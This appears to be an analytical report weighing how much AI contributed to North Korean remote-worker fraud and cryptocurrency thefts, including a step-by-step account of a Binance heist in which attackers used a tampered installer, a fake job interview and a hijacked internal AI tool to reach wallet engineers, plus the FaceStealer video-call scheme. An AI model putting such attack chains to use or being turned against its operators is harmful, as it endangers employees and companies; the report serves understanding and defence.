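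AI seems to help less with staying hidden. The users whom OpenAI banned in February 2025 had asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, keeping odd hours or logging in from unexpected countries. A good excuse may satisfy a manager, but security software can still flag the login. In April 2026 Microsoft described a spike in "impossible travel" alerts among suspected North Korean hires during their first months. Security software raises these alerts when one account signs in from two places too far apart for the time between. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft measured whether workers who use AI keep their jobs longer than those who don't.

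### What the counts of hires show

CrowdStrike's count is the most relevant because it covers jobs rather than applications. In the year to June 2025, the company investigated more than 320 incidents in which North Koreans had obtained work as remote software developers. It said this was a 220% increase, which implies about 100 incidents the year before, and credited generative AI with helping the workers at every stage of hiring and employment.

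The figure counts the hires that CrowdStrike found. Wider publicity about the scheme gave employers more reason to look for North Korean staff, and those who looked may have discovered people who had worked for them for some time. General growth in CrowdStrike's monitoring is a weaker explanation, since the total number of intrusions it recorded rose by only 27% over the same period. A more determined search for this fraud could still account for much of the difference.

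Some of the increase may be real but have causes other than AI. Microsoft ties the scheme to the spread of remote hiring since the pandemic, though that began too early to explain by itself why the count tripled in 2024–25. More facilitators would also mean more jobs, but their effect is hard to separate from AI's, because the users OpenAI banned had drafted their appeals for hosts with ChatGPT. AI companies can't settle the matter from their own records, because each sees only its own users. A rise in one company's banned accounts may reflect better detection or workers switching from a rival.

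When CrowdStrike (2026) announced its next annual report in August, the highlights included no new count of infiltrated companies. CrowdStrike had earlier reported that Famous Chollima's activity more than doubled in 2025. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) attributes 44% of all technology-sector intrusions in the year to June 2026 to the group, while intrusions in the sector as a whole rose by 5%. But CrowdStrike had begun to include automated attacks, and it also uses the name Famous Chollima for hackers who sent infected code to cryptocurrency developers, so a larger share for the group does not necessarily mean more workers on payrolls.

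CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Nisos and Flare all sell products or services that help employers find North Korean IT workers, so they have access to real cases and also a reason to stress the danger. Days after GitLab's report appeared, Shahbuddin and Halbert (2026) used it in *Extending GitLab's Findings* to present hiring data from a meeting-security product sold by their employer, Pindrop. Data on suspicious candidates in general include ordinary cheats, who may use the same face filters and chatbots as North Koreans.

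One set of records avoids both problems, because a North Korean manager kept it to track his own team. GitLab found his records of a cell, probably in Beijing, whose seven workers did freelance programming under false identities. The cell earned $1.64 million between the start of 2022 and September 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. Its workers averaged about $14,000 each per quarter, less than half the $30,000 they would have earned by meeting the $10,000 monthly quota that the MSMT reports.

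The cell earned most in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and least in the third quarter of 2025, when each worker brought in more than $11,000. This is only one cell, and GitLab does not report how much the cell's members used AI. Chatbots may even have reduced the cell's earnings, if clients who once paid freelancers for simple websites began to make their own. GitLab suggests that growing public awareness of the scheme may have caused the decline in 2025. If so, the cell might have earned even less without AI.

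## Whether AI explains the record cryptocurrency thefts

North Korea's thefts have grown far more than its IT workers' earnings appear to have. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, more than four times what Bybit had lost the year before. The FBI attributes both thefts to TraderTraitor. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, called the Binance accusation "absurd" (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

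Within days, security experts, a lawyer and Binance's founder had all brought up AI, but they did not all mean the same thing. Hackers can use their own AI in an attack, for instance to write a lure, or they can take over an AI tool that the victim already uses. In its published findings, Binance documents a hijacked tool but doesn't say whether the hackers also used AI of their own.

### How the Binance theft unfolded

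Binance (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on its wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool. To install it, the engineer downloaded Homebrew, a program for adding software to Macs, but hackers had tampered with this copy and promoted it through a search advertisement. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. AI was part of the bait, since the engineer wanted an AI tool, but Binance reports no use of AI by the hackers at this step.

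In September, a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job-hunting site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. Someone posing as a human-resources representative held a live video interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. The supposed chief executive of a fictitious company joined the next interview, and the engineer was persuaded to download an "assignment". *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the engineer put it on a work computer, where hidden code ran during setup and evaded the security software.

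AI use is at most suspected in the September step. A deepfake could have supplied the interviewer's face, and a chatbot could have written the assignment, but Binance mentions neither. The hackers would not have needed them either. TraderTraitor had already used a fake recruiter to rob DMM Bitcoin. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, pointed out that experts had been warning about phony interviews for years.

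On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines. One belonged to the engineer they had identified in June and the other to a colleague who also worked on wallets. This is the only step where Binance documents a working AI system.

Binance has not explained what the tool did. If it could run commands on colleagues' computers, the hackers could have used it like any other administrator's program, and its permissions would have mattered more than the model inside it. They may instead have manipulated the model into doing something its designers had tried to prevent. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem.

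On 29 October the hackers logged on to the colleague's computer, used credentials taken from the first engineer, and ran a script that let them order transfers through Binance's internal signing service. Greig reports that almost $400 million left in the first transactions, followed by $1.4 billion in bitcoin. The remaining $4.5 billion or so appears to have depended on an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. The hackers delegated them to their own program, so money kept leaving after Binance had suspended withdrawals. The last transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

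Binance's account of that day does not mention AI, yet those four hours largely determined the size of the loss. If the hackers had got only the first two batches, they would have taken about $1.8 billion, not much more than in the Bybit theft.

Binance's report doesn't mention the hackers using AI on their own computers, but this is weak evidence that they used none. Investigators could examine infected machines and access records, but if the hackers had used a chatbot to pick out promising engineers or draft the final script, it would have left little or no trace there. Binance also calls the report an initial one and is withholding some technical details.

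### The dispute over AI's part

On 2 November, the day before Binance published its findings, Bloomberg quoted security experts who believed that North Korean hackers might be using AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. They pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, stresses that, despite the article's headline, this was the experts' unconfirmed assessment.

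이 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, made a similar inference on the same day in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, acknowledging that AI use was unconfirmed but thinking it likely because the hackers had broken into one of the world's leading exchanges. But the difficulty of a theft is a poor guide to whether the hackers used AI. The Axie Infinity theft came before ChatGPT, and the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* traces it to a fake job offer on LinkedIn. 이's warning that a company's own AI agent could become a route for attackers is more plausible.

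Binance's leaders have encouraged the idea that AI was involved but have said little about how. Richard Teng, the co-chief executive, listed "AI techniques" among the hackers' methods, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). He gave no detail and may simply have meant the hijacked tool. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told Yahoo Finance that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treats this as blaming AI for the breach, but the quoted remark is about hacking in general. An exchange also has some reason to emphasise its attackers' technology, because doing so draws attention away from its own permissions.

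Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. Segal said the poisoned software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and excessive permissions were all familiar, and that "none of it required a model". Cybore makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has no obvious commercial reason to play down AI-made impostors.

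Segal's argument shows that the hackers could have managed those steps without AI, but they may still have used it, for example to write a convincing recruiter's message faster. If AI only saved time, the theft would probably have happened anyway, perhaps later, and AI would have added little to the amount stolen.

The effect of the hijacked AI tool is harder to judge. If the hackers needed it to reach the wallet engineers, they would not have taken any of the $6.34 billion without AI, even if they brought none of their own. If they could have reached the engineers another way from the computer they already controlled, the tool at most made the theft faster. The Bybit hackers succeeded without any known AI tool, but Binance has not published enough to show whether hackers could have done the same on its network.

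This sort of amplification would come from victims' adoption of AI and would depend little on North Korea's skill with it. UNC1069 tampered with victims' coding assistants, also in 2026, which suggests that Binance's case is not entirely isolated. Companies that let AI tools act on many computers may be giving intruders a new way to move between them. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to accelerate thefts on this scale soon, but that forecast does not explain how the Binance theft happened.

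### FaceStealer and the use of real faces

US authorities have documented the hackers' own use of AI in a scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer. The scheme brought in more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The Justice Department refers to "super intelligence" in the scheme, but this is the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind, not just unusually powerful systems.

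The hackers use a Telegram, LinkedIn or similar account stolen from an earlier victim to invite one of that person's contacts to a video meeting. The link leads to a fake Zoom or Teams page, where the target sees what look like several participants but are recordings of previous victims. The hackers then pretend there is a technical fault, such as a problem with the target's sound, and offer a "fix" that installs malware. Meanwhile, they record the target's webcam so they can show the footage to the next target.

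The FBI obtained a warrant to seize more than 900 of these webcam videos. The hackers sometimes also used AI to make deepfake videos of prominent people in cryptocurrency, but the scheme relies mostly on the real recordings. Each successful hack gives them a face and past conversations to imitate, along with a list of contacts, so the number of possible targets grows without any need for AI.

Deepfakes let the hackers impersonate people they have never recorded, which could help if some victims would be persuaded by a famous investor's face but not by an acquaintance's. But the authorities have not said how many victims saw a deepfake or how much those victims lost. The $400 million is the total stolen by a scheme that used AI, and the part that depended on AI may be small. AI has not been firmly linked to the largest theft either. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the hackers had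 used FaceStealer against Binance.

AI has a stronger reported connection to a much smaller theft. In April 2026, hackers used AI-enabled social engineering to compromise employees of Zerion, a cryptocurrency wallet company, and stole about $100,000 from its internal wallets. OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) describes AI as central to the breach, although the entry is an AI-generated summary. Even if that description is right, the Binance hackers stole more than 60,000 times as much.

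### What the hackers got from chatbots

In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts for activity potentially associated with known North Korean hacking groups. The users had asked for help with code for breaking into computers through remote-login software, and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. Using the chatbot also exposed their malicious programs, because while troubleshooting they revealed web addresses where they kept them. OpenAI passed the programs on for scanning, and security companies began to detect them.

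That October, OpenAI reported banning Korean-speaking users who had sought help with malware and phishing. It concluded from its cases as a whole that its models had not given attackers new offensive capabilities. It did not connect either set of accounts to a particular cryptocurrency theft.

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic said the group behind Contagious Interview, a campaign that infects job seekers' computers through fake recruitment, had tried to open accounts on Claude. Automated checks banned the accounts before anyone entered a prompt, so the hackers got no help from Claude, though they may have turned to another model.

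### Why annual totals cannot measure AI's effect

If AI were greatly increasing theft, one might expect the yearly figures to show it. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025, an increase of about 51%. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, had already counted more than $2 billion for 2025 by that October. Theft therefore appears to have grown strongly while the hackers were adopting AI.

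The growth disappears without the Bybit theft of about $1.5 billion. The other thefts in 2025 total $520 million, some 61% less than the total for 2024. If we also exclude the largest theft of 2024, the $308 million taken from DMM Bitcoin, the fall is still about half. The MSMT's stricter count gives a similar result. The same data can therefore show theft growing by half or shrinking by half, depending on how an analyst treats the largest thefts.

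Binance makes the imbalance greater. The security company CertiK, in a report summarised in Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*, put North Korea's takings at $6.75 billion over a decade, $2.6 billion of it in the 18 months before the report. Adding Binance to those 18 months gives the following rough division:

| Theft | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.34 billion | 71% |
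| Bybit | $1.5 billion | 17% |
| All others | $1.1 billion | 12% |

The table leaves out any thefts between CertiK's cut-off and the attack on Binance, but they would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern. If AI had doubled the takings from every theft in the last row, it would have added about $550 million. That is a very large sum for North Korea but only 6% of the total, so an analyst looking at the total could easily miss it. An analyst could also mistake a single lucky theft that didn't involve AI for the arrival of a powerful new technology.

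TRM Labs, a third tracing company, describes the same concentration. Constantin reports that its head of policy, Ari Redbord, said North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening at Binance as in the previous six years combined. TRM also attributed about 76% of all cryptocurrency hacking losses in the first four months of 2026 to North Korea. Much of that came from two attacks in April, on KelpDAO and on Drift, a trading platform that lost $290 million. North Korea's share can also rise because other thieves steal less.

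The companies' explanations focus on how hackers deceive people. Chainalysis points to North Korean workers placed inside cryptocurrency firms and to hackers who pose as recruiters, while Elliptic says that most of the 2025 thefts began with social engineering. TRM's April report described weeks of targeted manipulation, and researchers suggested that AI may have helped, alongside face-to-face meetings. CertiK noted that hackers made fewer attacks and aimed at richer targets. AI could help them choose those targets, but because the number of attacks fell, higher volume is unlikely to explain the larger takings.

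The state also can't spend everything its hackers steal. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left the hackers with at most $3.5 billion to launder. Greig reports that Elliptic counted some 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets, and that the launderers switched to a new wallet every 25 seconds. That pace requires automation, but an ordinary script can create wallets and move coins, so the speed doesn't show that AI was involved.

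### Why more attacks need not bring more money

Hacking a large number of victims can bring in little money. WaterPlum, the group behind Contagious Interview, infected some 30,000 devices and took about $10.7 million, or roughly $360 per device. The Binance hackers took almost 600 times WaterPlum's total after compromising a handful of engineers.

AI helps most clearly with the kind of work that WaterPlum does in bulk, such as writing messages to job seekers, inventing recruiters and producing variations of code. If AI doubled the number of infections and the average amount stolen per infection stayed the same, the group would gain another $10.7 million. That would seriously harm thousands of people, but it is less than 0.2% of what Binance lost. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* finds that small thefts together rival the largest ones in value and cautions against dismissing them, but its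 comparison doesn't appear to include Binance.

The number of attempts could matter more if each one is also a chance at a very large theft. An infected job seeker may work at an exchange, as did the Binance engineer who downloaded the fake assignment. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Suppose the hackers made 58 attempts, each with the same chance of success, and would have made only 29 without AI. AI would then have roughly doubled the chance of a very large theft, even if every step of the successful attempt used old methods. Binance has not published a comparable count for the years before the hackers had chatbots, so there is no way yet to tell whether the number of attempts rose.
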